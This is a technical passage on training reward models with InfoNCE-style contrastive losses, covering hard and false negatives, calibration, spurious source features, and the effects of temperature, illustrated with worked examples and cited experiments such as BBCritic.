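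A trained model ranks the negatives even without graded labels. A near miss shares many features with the chosen responses to other prompts, so it should score higher than nonsense. But if the hard negatives in the dataset share a feature, such as polished writing, training repeatedly penalizes that feature and could push near misses below nonsense. The loss on any one prompt is compatible with either order.

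### A utility or a density ratio

The meaning of a trained score depends on where the labels came from. If people chose among the candidates according to Luce's rule, the score is a utility, and the difference between two responses' scores determines the odds that people would pick one over the other.

If a developer manufactured the negatives, nobody made a choice. The developer took one response from a source of good responses and $n$ from a source of bad ones, and training taught the model to find the one from the good source. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, the paper that introduced InfoNCE, derived the best possible score for this kind of task. Let $q_c(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the good source produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q_r(y \mid x)$ the same for the bad source. If all the responses are independent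 draws, Bayes' rule gives the probability that response $i$ is the good one:

$$P(i) = \frac{q_c(y_i \mid x)\prod_{l \neq i} q_r(y_l \mid x)}{\sum_j q_c(y_j \mid x)\prod_{l \neq j} q_r(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{q_c(y_i \mid x)/q_r(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j q_c(y_j \mid x)/q_r(y_j \mid x)}.$$

The softmax matches these probabilities when

$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau} = \log \frac{q_c(y \mid x)}{q_r(y \mid x)} + C(x).$$

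The score is then a log density ratio, which measures how much more likely the response is to come from the good source than from the bad one. The best score doesn't depend on the number of negatives. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss determines the ratio only up to an arbitrary factor for each context, which appears here as $C(x)$.

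A density ratio can be a poor measure of quality. Suppose human experts write the chosen responses and a language model writes the rejected ones. The language model opens 60% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the experts open 1% of theirs with it. The reward model is not very good at arithmetic, so it classifies the answer as correct in 90% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones. If the two properties are independent within each source, their log ratios add as follows.

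| Answer looks | Opens with "Certainly!" | Log density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| right | no | 3.1 |
| wrong | no | −1.3 |
| right | yes | −1.9 |
| wrong | yes | −6.3 |

The best possible model under this loss scores a right-looking answer that opens with "Certainly!" below a wrong-looking answer that doesn't. These scores correctly estimate which source each response came from, but they are absurd as judgments of quality. If both sources used the opening equally often, its log ratio would be zero and it would not affect the score.

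The speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues are probably a real example of this. They trained a model to pick the true continuation of a recording from a set of clips, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from the model's internal vectors. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. With a mix of speakers, the model could often find the right clip by recognising the voice, so picking correctly depended less on learning the speech sounds.

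The density ratio is much more useful when one language model writes all the responses and a reliable checker sorts them into right and wrong. The ratio $q_c/q_r$ then equals the odds that the response is right, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the prompt. The model being trained can still exploit any pattern that is more common in the wrong answers, but it can't exploit differences between two writers.

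### BBCritic and the order of errors

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, tested directly whether a model trained with InfoNCE puts different kinds of error in a sensible order. When an agent that operates phone apps proposes several actions, such as tapping a button or scrolling, their model, BBCritic, scores them and picks the best one. Unlike a scalar reward model, BBCritic turns the instruction and each action into vectors, both in the context of the current screenshot, and scores the action by the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature is 0.02, a low value that makes up for the narrow range of cosine scores.

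Sun and colleagues trained versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the chosen response was the recorded correct action, and the negatives were the other interactive elements on the screen, about 58 per example. In the second, a vision-language model attempted each step 64 times, and the attempts that differed from the recorded action became hard negatives, about 25 per example. Each stage used about 190,000 examples. The labels only separated the recorded action from everything else.

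For evaluation, Sun and colleagues built BBBench, which contains 18,192 actions on 591 screens. Human annotators sorted the actions into four levels. If the task is to buy a black sweater, "Buy Now" is optimal and "Add to Cart" is suboptimal (valid but slower). Tapping the cart icon is a semantic distractor (related to the task but wrong), and "Back" is an unrelated error. When annotators disagreed, the team ran the action in an emulator to see whether it advanced the task.

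The table shows how often each model scored an action above one from the next level down on the same screen, where chance is 50%. GAIA is a critic trained to classify single actions as correct or wrong. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were prompted to rate the actions from 0 to 10. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the base model of both GAIA and BBCritic-7B.

| Model | Optimal above suboptimal | Suboptimal above distractor | Distractor above unrelated |
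|---|---|---|---|
| BBCritic-3B | 81.0% | 51.2% | 66.1% |
| BBCritic-7B | 78.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |
| GAIA | 77.2% | 45.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.3% | 46.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 59.8% | 75.0% |

BBCritic learned to score related errors above unrelated ones, although its labels treated them alike. Its 7-billion-parameter version was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for its base model. The true improvement may be somewhat smaller, since a scale from 0 to 10 produces many ties, which count as half right. The results support only part of Sun and colleagues' claim that BBCritic recovers the whole hierarchy of actions without having seen it in training.

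But BBCritic could hardly tell weak but valid actions from plausible wrong ones. BBBench has only 652 suboptimal actions, so its results of 51.2% and 52.7% may not differ from chance. This failure is important because it concerns whether an action works. The training labels probably explain it, since a valid action that differs from the recorded one becomes a negative, and "Add to Cart" and the cart icon therefore get the same label. Relatedness to the instruction can still separate distractors from unrelated errors, but it doesn't show whether a related action works.

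The paper also presents one screen on which BBCritic's scores follow all four levels, from 8.56 for the best action to 5.28 for the worst. Given the averages, this screen is not typical, but it illustrates how little the absolute value of a score means. The scores are cosines divided by 0.02, so the best action has a cosine of only 0.17 and the worst has 0.11.

BBCritic works well for choosing the best of several actions despite this weakness. On difficult tasks from the AndroidControl dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right next action 57.9% of the time by itself. This rose to 66.5% when BBCritic-3B picked from eight proposals.

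### What the BBCritic ablations add

Sun and colleagues varied several parts of the training, using the 3-billion-parameter model. The margin below is the average score of correct actions minus the average score of incorrect ones.

Without the second training stage, success on the difficult AndroidControl tasks dropped from 66.5% to 61.3%, and the margin from 0.99 to 0.72. Without the first stage, success dropped only to 64.3%, but the margin fell to 0.53. The hard negatives in the second stage seem to have mattered more for choosing the right action, and the many easy negatives in the first stage more for the size of the margin. However, neither shortened version got extra training to make up for the missing stage.

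Sun and colleagues tested a different source of negatives by replacing the failed attempts in the second stage with the screen elements that the model scored highest. The share of cases in which the top-ranked action was correct fell from 66.2% to 60.5%. Hardness alone was apparently not enough, perhaps because the model had already seen those elements in the first stage. A measure of overall ranking quality on BBBench also fell, from 80.5 to 69.8. That difference is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper a very similar model with the same kind of hard negatives as the better version scores 70.5.

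**Label noise.** Randomly flipping up to 5% of the labels reduced the margin by about 13% for BBCritic and 65% for a binary critic. Real labelling errors may be more harmful because they are concentrated among near misses. In *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (2026), a study of search ranking, InfoNCE went from among the best losses to the worst when the negatives came only from the top 50 search results, probably because many of those results were relevant.

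Sun and colleagues used data from the first stage to compare InfoNCE with binary cross-entropy, which pushes each score up or down independently of the others.

| Loss | Success, 2 negatives | Success, 16 negatives | Margin, 2 negatives | Margin, 16 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.6% | 66.4% | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 54.4% | 50.8% | 0.24 | −0.30 |

InfoNCE was already 11 points ahead with two negatives, and increasing the number to 16 added less than a point. Most of its advantage in this experiment therefore came from comparing actions with each other, which pairwise losses also do. Sun and colleagues argue from theory that pairwise losses are strictly weaker than InfoNCE, but they didn't test one.

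**Amount of data.** Using all the AndroidControl data instead of a quarter of it raised the margin from 0.76 to 1.14 but hardly changed overall ranking quality (70.3 and 70.5), as one would expect from a loss that keeps widening gaps after the order has settled. The paper also says the extra data sharpened the boundary between suboptimal actions and distractors. Accuracy there rose from 48.2%, just below chance, to 51.2%, just above it.

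### Better ranking, worse calibration

In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the same hard negatives. They trained a model to match terms with their dictionary definitions by cosine similarity, using 3.3 million pairs that each contained either two synonyms or a term and its definition. They made hard negatives by editing correct definitions, for example by inserting "not" or replacing a word with its antonym.

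The main version used InfoNCE with the other definitions in the batch as negatives and applied a separate binary cross-entropy loss to the hard negatives. The alternative put the hard negatives into the softmax.

| Measure | Separate loss | Hard negatives in the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Correct definition in the top ten | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Separating matching from non-matching pairs (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.905 |
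| Separating definitions from negated copies (AUC) | 0.980 | 0.798 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pair scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. Putting the hard negatives into the softmax slightly improved the ranking of definitions for a given term, but made the scores much worse at separating correct pairs from incorrect ones. Each version was trained only once, so the 1.2-point gain in ranking could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one on negated definitions. Still, hard negatives in the softmax were probably better than none, since a model with slightly different pooling and no hard negatives scored only 0.528 on negation.

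Mohr and colleagues think the softmax dilutes the hard negatives, because they share a limited total push with all the other definitions in the batch. Another possible explanation is that the softmax loss is shift-invariant. Both AUC figures compare scores across different terms. The model might score "is not a warm-blooded vertebrate" below the correct definition of the same term, yet above the correct definition of another term. Binary cross-entropy penalises this, but the softmax loss does not. Measuring how often each definition outscores its own negated copy would show how much of the drop comes from shifts between terms.

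Dilution should be less of a problem for reward models when all the negatives are hard answers to the same prompt, but shifts between prompts would remain.

### Using the score as a reward

Shifts in reward level between prompts do little harm in reinforcement learning, because the aim is to make better responses to a given prompt more likely than worse ones. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, but the distances between those rewards matter a great deal.

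Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward has low variance over the responses the policy writes, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

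They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, after putting the rewards on a common scale. One reward model was built to rank every pair correctly but with compressed gaps between the scores, and the policy improved significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate models. Across the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's true improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because the policy has more time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

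InfoNCE-style training could raise or lower the variance of a policy's rewards, depending on the policy. In the example with free scores, training the reward model reduces the variance from 2.1 to 0.7 for a weak policy that gives the three wrong answers equally often, because the negatives' scores move closer together. For a stronger policy that gives the correct answer half the time and the polished wrong answer the other half, the variance rises from 0.06 to 5.6. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the better of two reward models for one policy can be the worse one for another.

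A reward model trained this way may therefore give a poor training signal to a policy that rarely produces good answers. Whether the lost score differences among wrong answers would have helped depends on the task. An almost correct proof should get more reward than a blank page, but a polished wrong answer to a simple question probably shouldn't get more than a blunt one. Razin and colleagues trained their own reward models with Bradley-Terry, so their experiments don't show how large these effects are under an InfoNCE-style loss.

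Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking of the responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, regardless of the gaps between its scores.

### Using the score against a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold is riskier. Suppose a developer discards every response that scores below 0. If the constant is 3 for one prompt and −3 for another, the filter may keep a bad answer to the first and discard a good answer to the second. No single threshold can fix this, because the error differs from prompt to prompt. In practice the constants are not completely arbitrary, since one set of weights produces all the scores. Mohr and colleagues' softmax version still reached an AUC of 0.905 across terms.

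One remedy is to add a loss that depends on the level of each score, such as binary cross-entropy. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) points out that binary cross-entropy and the softmax loss reach their minimums at different scores. Suppose one item has an 80% chance of being relevant and another has a 40% chance. Under binary cross-entropy, the best gap between their scores is the difference in log-odds, 1.79. Under the softmax loss, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the chances, 0.69. The paper replaces the exponentials of the scores in the softmax with sigmoids, so that both losses reach their minimum at the same scores.

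Ryu and colleagues keep the softmax but add an option for "none of these". They train on some groups that contain no positive item and add a constant to the denominator, so that shifting all the scores changes the loss. This determines the level of the density ratio. It made their estimates of mutual information much more accurate but didn't improve the learned representations on other tasks. Training a reward model this way would mean including some prompts for which every candidate is bad.

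A developer who already has a trained model can score a reference answer to the same prompt and set the threshold on the difference between the two scores. Subtracting the scores cancels the constant for the prompt, but every prompt then needs an acceptable reference answer.

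## Where hard negatives come from and how their labels go wrong

Most preference datasets supply one rejected response per prompt, and it is often easy to spot. A developer who wants several hard negatives has to find or write them. Their source affects which mistakes the reward model learns to catch and how often a good answer is mislabeled as a negative.

### Five sources

The table gives one invented negative from each main source for the question "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11?"

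| Source | Example | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Other samples from the same policy | "0.11, because 11 is more than 9." | To reject mistakes the policy really makes |
| High-scoring mistakes, found with the current reward model | The polished wrong answer, which scores 1.5 | To reject whatever fools the reward model now |
| Answers from another model | "0.11 has more digits, so it is larger." | To reject mistakes the policy rarely makes |
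| A small edit to a correct answer | "0.11 is larger." | To check the one fact that changed |
| New wrong answers written to carry a surface feature | "What a clever question! 0.11 is larger." | To give no credit for flattery |

The policy's own mistakes are probably the most relevant, because the reward model will have to reject them in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), on scoring the individual steps of a solution, samples four wrong answers per question from the model itself. If the model keeps answering correctly, the method uses edits such as flipping a sign instead. Stronger policies need more sampling because they make fewer mistakes. If the policy answers the decimals question correctly 95% of the time, a developer needs about 60 samples to collect three wrong answers. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented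 DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), on training a policy, uses a verifier to select flawed solutions that are nearly right and that the model is confident in.

The usual reason for mining negatives with the current model is that easy ones provide only a weak training signal, as *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) explains. *MagicSelector* (2026) trains a model that picks tools for an AI agent, starting with random negatives. The current model then scores the candidate tools, and the highest-scoring wrong ones become negatives for the next round. These negatives become easy as training continues. In the earlier example with free scores, training lowered the polished wrong answer's score from 1.5 to −0.2, and by then the answer provided little training signal. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025), on text embeddings, checks each negative's score during training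 and replaces the negative once it is no longer hard. The check adds almost no computation, because the loss already requires the score.

Other models supply a wider range of mistakes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark of paired trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages and tool calls. About 70% of the trajectories are natural runs by several models, 22% contain edits by a language model and 8% contain errors inserted by rule. They left the mix unequal because adding examples of rare categories tended to produce negatives that were weak or had artefacts. Sun and colleagues also trained BBCritic on another model's failed attempts.

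*StructReward* (2026) has a strong model rewrite one step of a correct solution, and a program then checks that nothing else changed. It trains a policy on the results with supervised learning, but the same construction would work for a reward model. A small edit doesn't always make a hard negative. In the running example, "0.11 is larger." differs from the correct answer by one number but scores two points lower. Wang and colleagues start from top-scoring trajectories and degrade one thing at a time, which is more likely to produce a negative that still scores well.

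A small edit leaves length and formatting almost unchanged, so it does little to directly train the reward model to stop rewarding them. To train against surface features, Zhou and colleagues generate several rejected responses that each have one, and train a scalar judge on them with the InfoNCE-style loss. Much of the other work here is on related tasks, such as search, tool selection and policy training.

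### A good answer among the negatives

A false negative is a response labelled as rejected that is at least as good as the chosen one. Suppose the policy also wrote "0.9, because 0.90 is more than 0.11." and the dataset labels every response except the reference answer as rejected. The reward model gives this response a score of 2.5 because of the explanation. The table shows the push on each score at $\tau = 1$, with a hinge margin of 1.

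| Response | Score | InfoNCE-style | Summed Bradley-Terry | Summed hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0.9 is larger." (chosen) | 2.0 | +0.705 | +1.119 | +2 |
| "0.9, because 0.90 is more than 0.11." (false negative) | 2.5 | −0.486 | −0.622 | −1 |
| Polished wrong answer | 1.5 | −0.179 | −0.378 | −1 |
| "0.11 is larger." | 0.0 | −0.040 | −0.119 | 0 |

Under the InfoNCE-style loss, the false negative gets the largest push of any negative because it has the highest score. Its share of the total downward push is 69%, compared with 56% under Bradley-Terry and 50% under hinge. The InfoNCE-style push is the smallest of the three in absolute terms, but common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the overall size of the gradient, so the shares probably matter more.

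The false negative also reduces the softmax push on the answers that are really wrong. Without it, the push on the polished wrong answer would be 0.348, about twice as large. The pairwise losses push the polished answer equally hard with or without the false negative. A better reward model can make the softmax problem worse. If it scored the explained answer at 3.5, that answer would take 86% of the softmax push.

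The hinge loss doesn't distinguish the false negative from the polished wrong answer, but it limits the eventual damage. It stops pushing the scores apart once the explained answer scores one point below the chosen one, while the other two losses keep widening the gap.

Sun and colleagues argue that InfoNCE tolerates doubtful labels because its push on a negative weakens once the chosen response scores clearly higher. This should protect a mediocre response wrongly labelled as bad. It helps much less when the false negative is as good as the chosen response, such as a near-copy, because the two should then score about the same.

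Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out. If each of the two right answers is labelled as chosen half the time, the softmax pushes the short one up by 0.205 on average and the one with an explanation up by 0.014, so their scores move towards being equal. Mistakes that all go the same way do the lasting damage. For example, if the chosen responses are always short reference answers and longer correct samples are always labelled as rejected, the reward model learns to penalise explanations.

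Choosing rejected answers with high reward-model scores as hard negatives makes false negatives more common among them. Suppose the policy is right half the time, and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers but never accepts a wrong one. About 5% of the rejected answers are then false negatives. Suppose also that the reward model scores 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones above some cutoff. If the developer keeps only the rejected answers above that cutoff, the share of false negatives rises to 29%.

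*MagicSelector* avoids the problem by removing every correct tool before it picks negatives. This requires a complete list of correct tools, and no such list exists for good answers to an open-ended prompt.

### Relabelling and filtering in search

The best evidence on false negatives comes from search rather than reward models. A search model learns from a query, a passage that an annotator marked as relevant, and a set of hard negatives. Annotators usually look at only a few passages per query, so they leave many relevant passages unmarked.

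Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o mini to look for relevant passages among the negatives and GPT-4o to recheck the ones it flagged. More than half of the training queries in MS MARCO, a widely used dataset, had at least one false negative, compared with about a third in Natural Questions and only 3% in SciDocsRR. They then trained two search models on data repaired in different ways. The scores below are nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

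| Treatment of false negatives | E5-base, 16 datasets | E5-base, 7 unseen datasets | Qwen2.5-7B, 16 datasets | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Discard the whole query | 0.506 | 0.423 | – | – |
| Remove only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Relabel them as relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Relabelling the false negatives worked best for both models. Removing them helped one model slightly and the other not at all. So training against them may have done little harm in this data, and much of the benefit may have come from the extra correct examples. With an InfoNCE-style loss, a developer of reward models could get the same benefit by turning a prompt with two good answers into two groups, each with one good answer as the chosen response and the other left out.

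Thakur and colleagues also trained a reranker, which reads a query and a passage together and returns one score, much as a scalar reward model does with a prompt and a response. Relabelling raised its average from 0.575 to 0.583. They suggest that rerankers may be more robust to false negatives than search models, but the evidence is weak, because the reranker's gain of 0.008 falls between the two search models' gains of 0.007 and 0.014. Scalar reward models could also be more vulnerable than this reranker. Most of the affected queries had one or two false negatives among some 20 hard negatives, and if a reward model trains on three or four negatives, a single false one could account for a far larger share of the gradient.

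GPT-4o's labels are not very reliable either. On 670 passages, its agreement with human assessors had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a query about whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used open models and a more cautious procedure. A language model copies the part of each passage that answers the query, or marks the passage as having no answer, and then ranks the copied snippets. The procedure relabels a negative as relevant if it ranks above the original relevant passage. It removes a negative from the training data if it contains an answer but ranks below that passage, and keeps passages with no answer as negatives.

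With Qwen3-32B as the labeller, this raised E5-base from 0.508 to 0.521 and a larger search model from 0.546 to 0.554. The E5-base gain is less certain because its baseline scores are identical to those Thakur and colleagues published, so the comparison is probably between training runs by two teams. The scores listed for relabelling without filtering also match, on all 16 datasets, the scores Thakur and colleagues published for removing the false negatives GPT-4o mini found. That is very likely a copying error, so we can't tell from the E5-base results how much relabelling contributes by itself.

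When Qwen3-8B, a weak labeller, repaired the data, E5-base scored 0.501, lower than it did with unrepaired data. Qwen3-8B relabelled or removed 7 of every 10 negatives, compared with 3.8 for the larger model, and presumably threw out many useful hard negatives.

### Discarding negatives by score

Discarding any negative that scores too close to the chosen response takes less work than relabelling. One rule from search keeps only negatives that score below 95% of the relevant passage's score. Choi and colleagues tested it on E5-base and got 0.511, close to the 0.508 for no repair. Merrick (2024), in *Embedding and Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, reports that the Arctic Embed search models did better when trained with an upper limit on similarity than with the hardest negatives available.

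A percentage rule makes no sense for most scalar reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. With the chosen response at 2.0, the limit is 1.9 and the polished wrong answer stays. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the ranking, but it would raise the limit to 96.9, and the rule would discard all the negatives in the example. A limit on the gap between the chosen response's score and the negative's score avoids this problem.

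But a limit on scores can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one that the model overrates. A rule that drops every negative scoring above the chosen response would remove the explained answer at 2.5 and keep the polished wrong answer at 1.5. If the polished answer scored 2.3, the rule would drop it too, even though it would then be most useful for training. This seems like a serious drawback for a developer who wants a judge to ignore surface features.

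Thakur and colleagues measured how well reranker scores identify false negatives. They ranked each query's negatives with existing rerankers and selected as many of the top-ranked ones as GPT-4o had labelled false negatives. With the best reranker for each dataset, 88% of the selected negatives were false negatives on SciDocsRR, but only 64% on HotpotQA and 53% on FiQA. Discarding the selected negatives on FiQA would therefore remove many that were worth keeping, nearly half of the total selected.

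### Verification by a second model

A second model can check the answers themselves, but it may be as biased toward polished text as the first. For questions with a definite answer, extracting the answer before judging it helps. The polished response is then reduced to "0.11", without its bold type and confident tone, and the explained one to "0.9". Choi and colleagues have some evidence for this from search, where ranking extracted snippets scored 0.521 and ranking whole passages scored 0.516.

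Open-ended responses need a more elaborate check. Wang and colleagues had three language models score each trajectory from 1 to 5 and took the median. Cases where the scores differed by two points or more went through another review and were discarded if they remained ambiguous. Another judge then compared the chosen and rejected trajectories directly, and only pairs with a consistent verdict were kept. None of the judges had generated any of the trajectories, which lowers the risk that a model approves its own style.

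Two human annotators then picked the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs, and their agreement with each other ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 on Cohen's kappa across the four task types. This shows that the pairs have fairly clear answers, but it doesn't directly measure how often the models' labels were right. Discarding ambiguous cases removes some of the hardest comparisons along with the mislabelled ones.

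### Learning how the negatives were made

Even if every label is correct, the reward model can learn to recognise the method that produced the negatives instead of what is wrong with them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Their reward model is a single linear layer applied to the internal vectors of a frozen vision-language model. They train it with a Bradley-Terry loss on batches of eight pairs, comparing every chosen caption with every rejected one.

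In one run, people wrote the chosen captions and the policy wrote the rejected ones for the same images. The resulting model was right 36% of the time on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs where chance is 50%. In four other tests, the model picked one of 16 captions written by the policy. It did worse than random in all four, with 41% to 43% of its picks mentioning an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 37% to 41% of random picks.

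Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to tell a human author from a language model. Language models wrote both responses in each benchmark pair, so this skill didn't help there, and it happened to favour the worse response. This is expected if the score is a log density ratio, and they prove a version of that result for their own loss. But the human and machine captions also differed in length and style, and length largely decides one category of the benchmark. The experiment therefore can't separate authorship from length, though both are differences between the sources rather than signs of accuracy.

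When the policy wrote the chosen captions too, and the rejected ones were altered copies of them, the two no longer differed in authorship and benchmark accuracy went back up to 69%. But the resulting model was no better than random at picking captions.

The main version avoids model-written negatives. Most of its rejected captions are human captions with a small change, such as turning a red fence into a blue one. Even these edits are detectable. When Li and colleagues made edits that kept the caption true, an untrained model's likelihoods still favoured the original 91% of the time. Their 2-billion-parameter reward model favoured it 51% of the time, so it apparently hadn't learned to penalise editing itself. The 8-billion-parameter one favoured it only 29% of the time, an odd bias towards the edited captions. The same kind of test is easy to run on a text reward model, where changing "0.9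 is larger." to "0.9 is bigger." should hardly change the score.

Matching the length of most pairs didn't make either model ignore length. About two thirds of the edited captions had exactly the same length as the original, and the rest were somewhat shorter on average. Scores still correlated with response length, at −0.57 in the smaller model and +0.44 in the larger one. A pair of equally long responses doesn't teach a model to prefer longer or shorter answers, but it doesn't remove a preference that comes from elsewhere.

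In a related experiment, captions of other images were the worst negatives. The model learned to reject 99% of them but scored 55.9% on the benchmark, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. Near-perfect accuracy on constructed negatives can therefore be a warning sign. Search developers call a similar problem "source-specific shortcuts". Merrick describes how some of them fill each training batch from a single dataset so that a model can't reject a passage merely because it comes from another dataset.

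*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids synthetic edits because they can leave artefacts. To train a model that scores solution steps, it uses a later step from the same solution as a negative for the current point. Suppose a solution rewrites 0.9 as 0.90, compares 90 with 11, and concludes that 0.9 is larger. The conclusion becomes a negative if it is placed directly after the first step. It is unedited text from the same author, so it has no editing artefacts. But it is also true, and a reader who doesn't mind a skipped step would call it a false negative.

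Sorting the policy's own responses with a checker may be the best way to avoid such traces. Li and colleagues retrained their reward model on 3,462 pairs made this way, most of them from questions with definite answers. The captions the retrained model picked from 16 candidates mentioned absent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the policy's default captions, and 4.1 points less often on prompts left out of training. The same checker labelled the caption pairs and measured the result, so this shows only that the captions mentioned fewer absent objects, not that they were better in general.

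The retrained model scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, another benchmark of response pairs, while the version trained on edited captions scored 67.9%. A developer choosing between the two sources of negatives by benchmark score would have kept the edited captions, even though the model trained on them was worse at picking captions.

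## How temperature and the number of negatives act

A developer who trains a reward model with the InfoNCE-style loss must choose a temperature and a number of negatives per prompt. The temperature controls how much of the downward push goes to the hardest negative. The number of negatives affects how far ahead the chosen response must be before the push fades. Most research on both settings used models that score by cosine similarity, and some of the findings don't apply to scalar reward models, whose scores have no upper or lower limit.

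### Temperature and the hardest negative

The push on a negative is its softmax probability divided by $\tau$, so the ratio of the pushes on negatives $i$ and $j$ is $e^{(s_i - s_j)/\tau}$. Halving the temperature squares this ratio. The table shows the effect on the four answers to "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11?", where the chosen answer scores 2.0. The middle columns give each negative's share of the downward push.

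| τ | Polished wrong answer (1.5) | "0.11 is larger." (0.0) | "I can't answer that." (−2.0) | Combined push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 34% | 27% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 61% | 29% | 11% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |

The combined push is weak at both ends of the table. At $\tau = 10$, dividing by $\tau$ makes it small. At $\tau = 0.1$, the model already gives the chosen answer a probability close to 1, so there is little left to correct.

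Near $\tau = 0$, only the top-scoring negative matters. Its push is about $1/\tau$, which can be very large, if it scores above the chosen response, and vanishes if it scores below. Multiplied by $\tau$, the loss approaches $\max(0,\, s_{\max} - s_c)$, where $s_{\max}$ is the score of the top-scoring negative. This is a zero-margin hinge loss applied to that negative alone.

At very high temperatures, every response has a softmax probability of about $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of negatives, so the loss lowers all the negative scores about equally. This raises the chosen score relative to the average negative score, regardless of how close any one negative's score is to the chosen score.

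*An Empirical Study of Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes choosing the temperature as a balance between these two extremes. In its tests on two graph datasets, performance rose and then fell as $\tau$ increased, but the changes were small. *Dynamically Scaled Temperature in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) also treats $\tau$ as the control for the relative weight of hard negatives.

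A low temperature is risky when the top-scoring negative is a false negative. In the earlier example, a correct answer with an explanation scored 2.5 and was mislabeled as a negative. It receives 53% of the push at $\tau = 2$, 69% at $\tau = 1$ and 88% at $\tau = 0.5$. If a developer doubts the labels of the hardest negatives, a higher temperature is safer.

The temperature can vary between comparisons. *Ranking Info Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2022) trains on several ranks of positives. It uses a low temperature to separate neighbouring ranks, where the closest items matter most, and a higher one to separate the lowest-ranked positives from the negatives. A developer with graded answers could do the same.

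### Free scores can cancel the temperature

Most scalar reward models compute the score as $s = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector at the last token and $w$ holds the weights of the scoring layer. The loss depends only on $s/\tau$, so halving $w$ and lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the halved scores are 1.0, 0.75, 0.0 and −1.0, and the hardest negative again gets 80% of the push.

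So the temperature doesn't change which rankings such a model can learn or how low its loss can go. It changes how training gets there. To see how, define the rescaled weights $v = w/\tau$, which determine the probabilities:

- **Learning rate.** The gradient on $w$ contains a factor of $1/\tau$, and converting the step from $w$ to $v$ adds another. Under plain gradient descent, $v$ therefore learns $1/\tau^2$ times as fast, or four times as fast at $\tau = 0.5$. Under Adam, which largely cancels the size of the gradient, it learns about twice as fast.
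- **Weight decay.** A penalty of $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ equals $\lambda \tau^2 \lVert v \rVert^2$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the penalty on the rescaled weights is a quarter as strong.
- **Early stopping.** Score gaps keep growing as training continues, so two runs with different temperatures will have reached different points after the same number of steps.

A new scoring layer often scores every response close to zero at first, so all the negatives get about the same push at any reasonable temperature. The shares in the table appear only after the scores have spread out.

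Zhou and colleagues trained their scalar judges at $\tau = 0.5$ for two passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.000005 and a weight decay of 0.01. They report results for no other temperature. Under a standard optimiser such as AdamW, weight decay at these settings would shrink the weights by only about 0.05% over 10,000 steps, so it probably did almost nothing to limit the scores. The learning rate and the length of training would have mattered much more.

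Their measurements of existing reward models also show that the scale of a model's scores has little to do with its accuracy. One Skywork model and one of the models released with RewardBench 2 were right on 83.0% and 83.1% of the same kind of unaltered pairs, respectively, but their average score gaps were 9.15 and 1.44.

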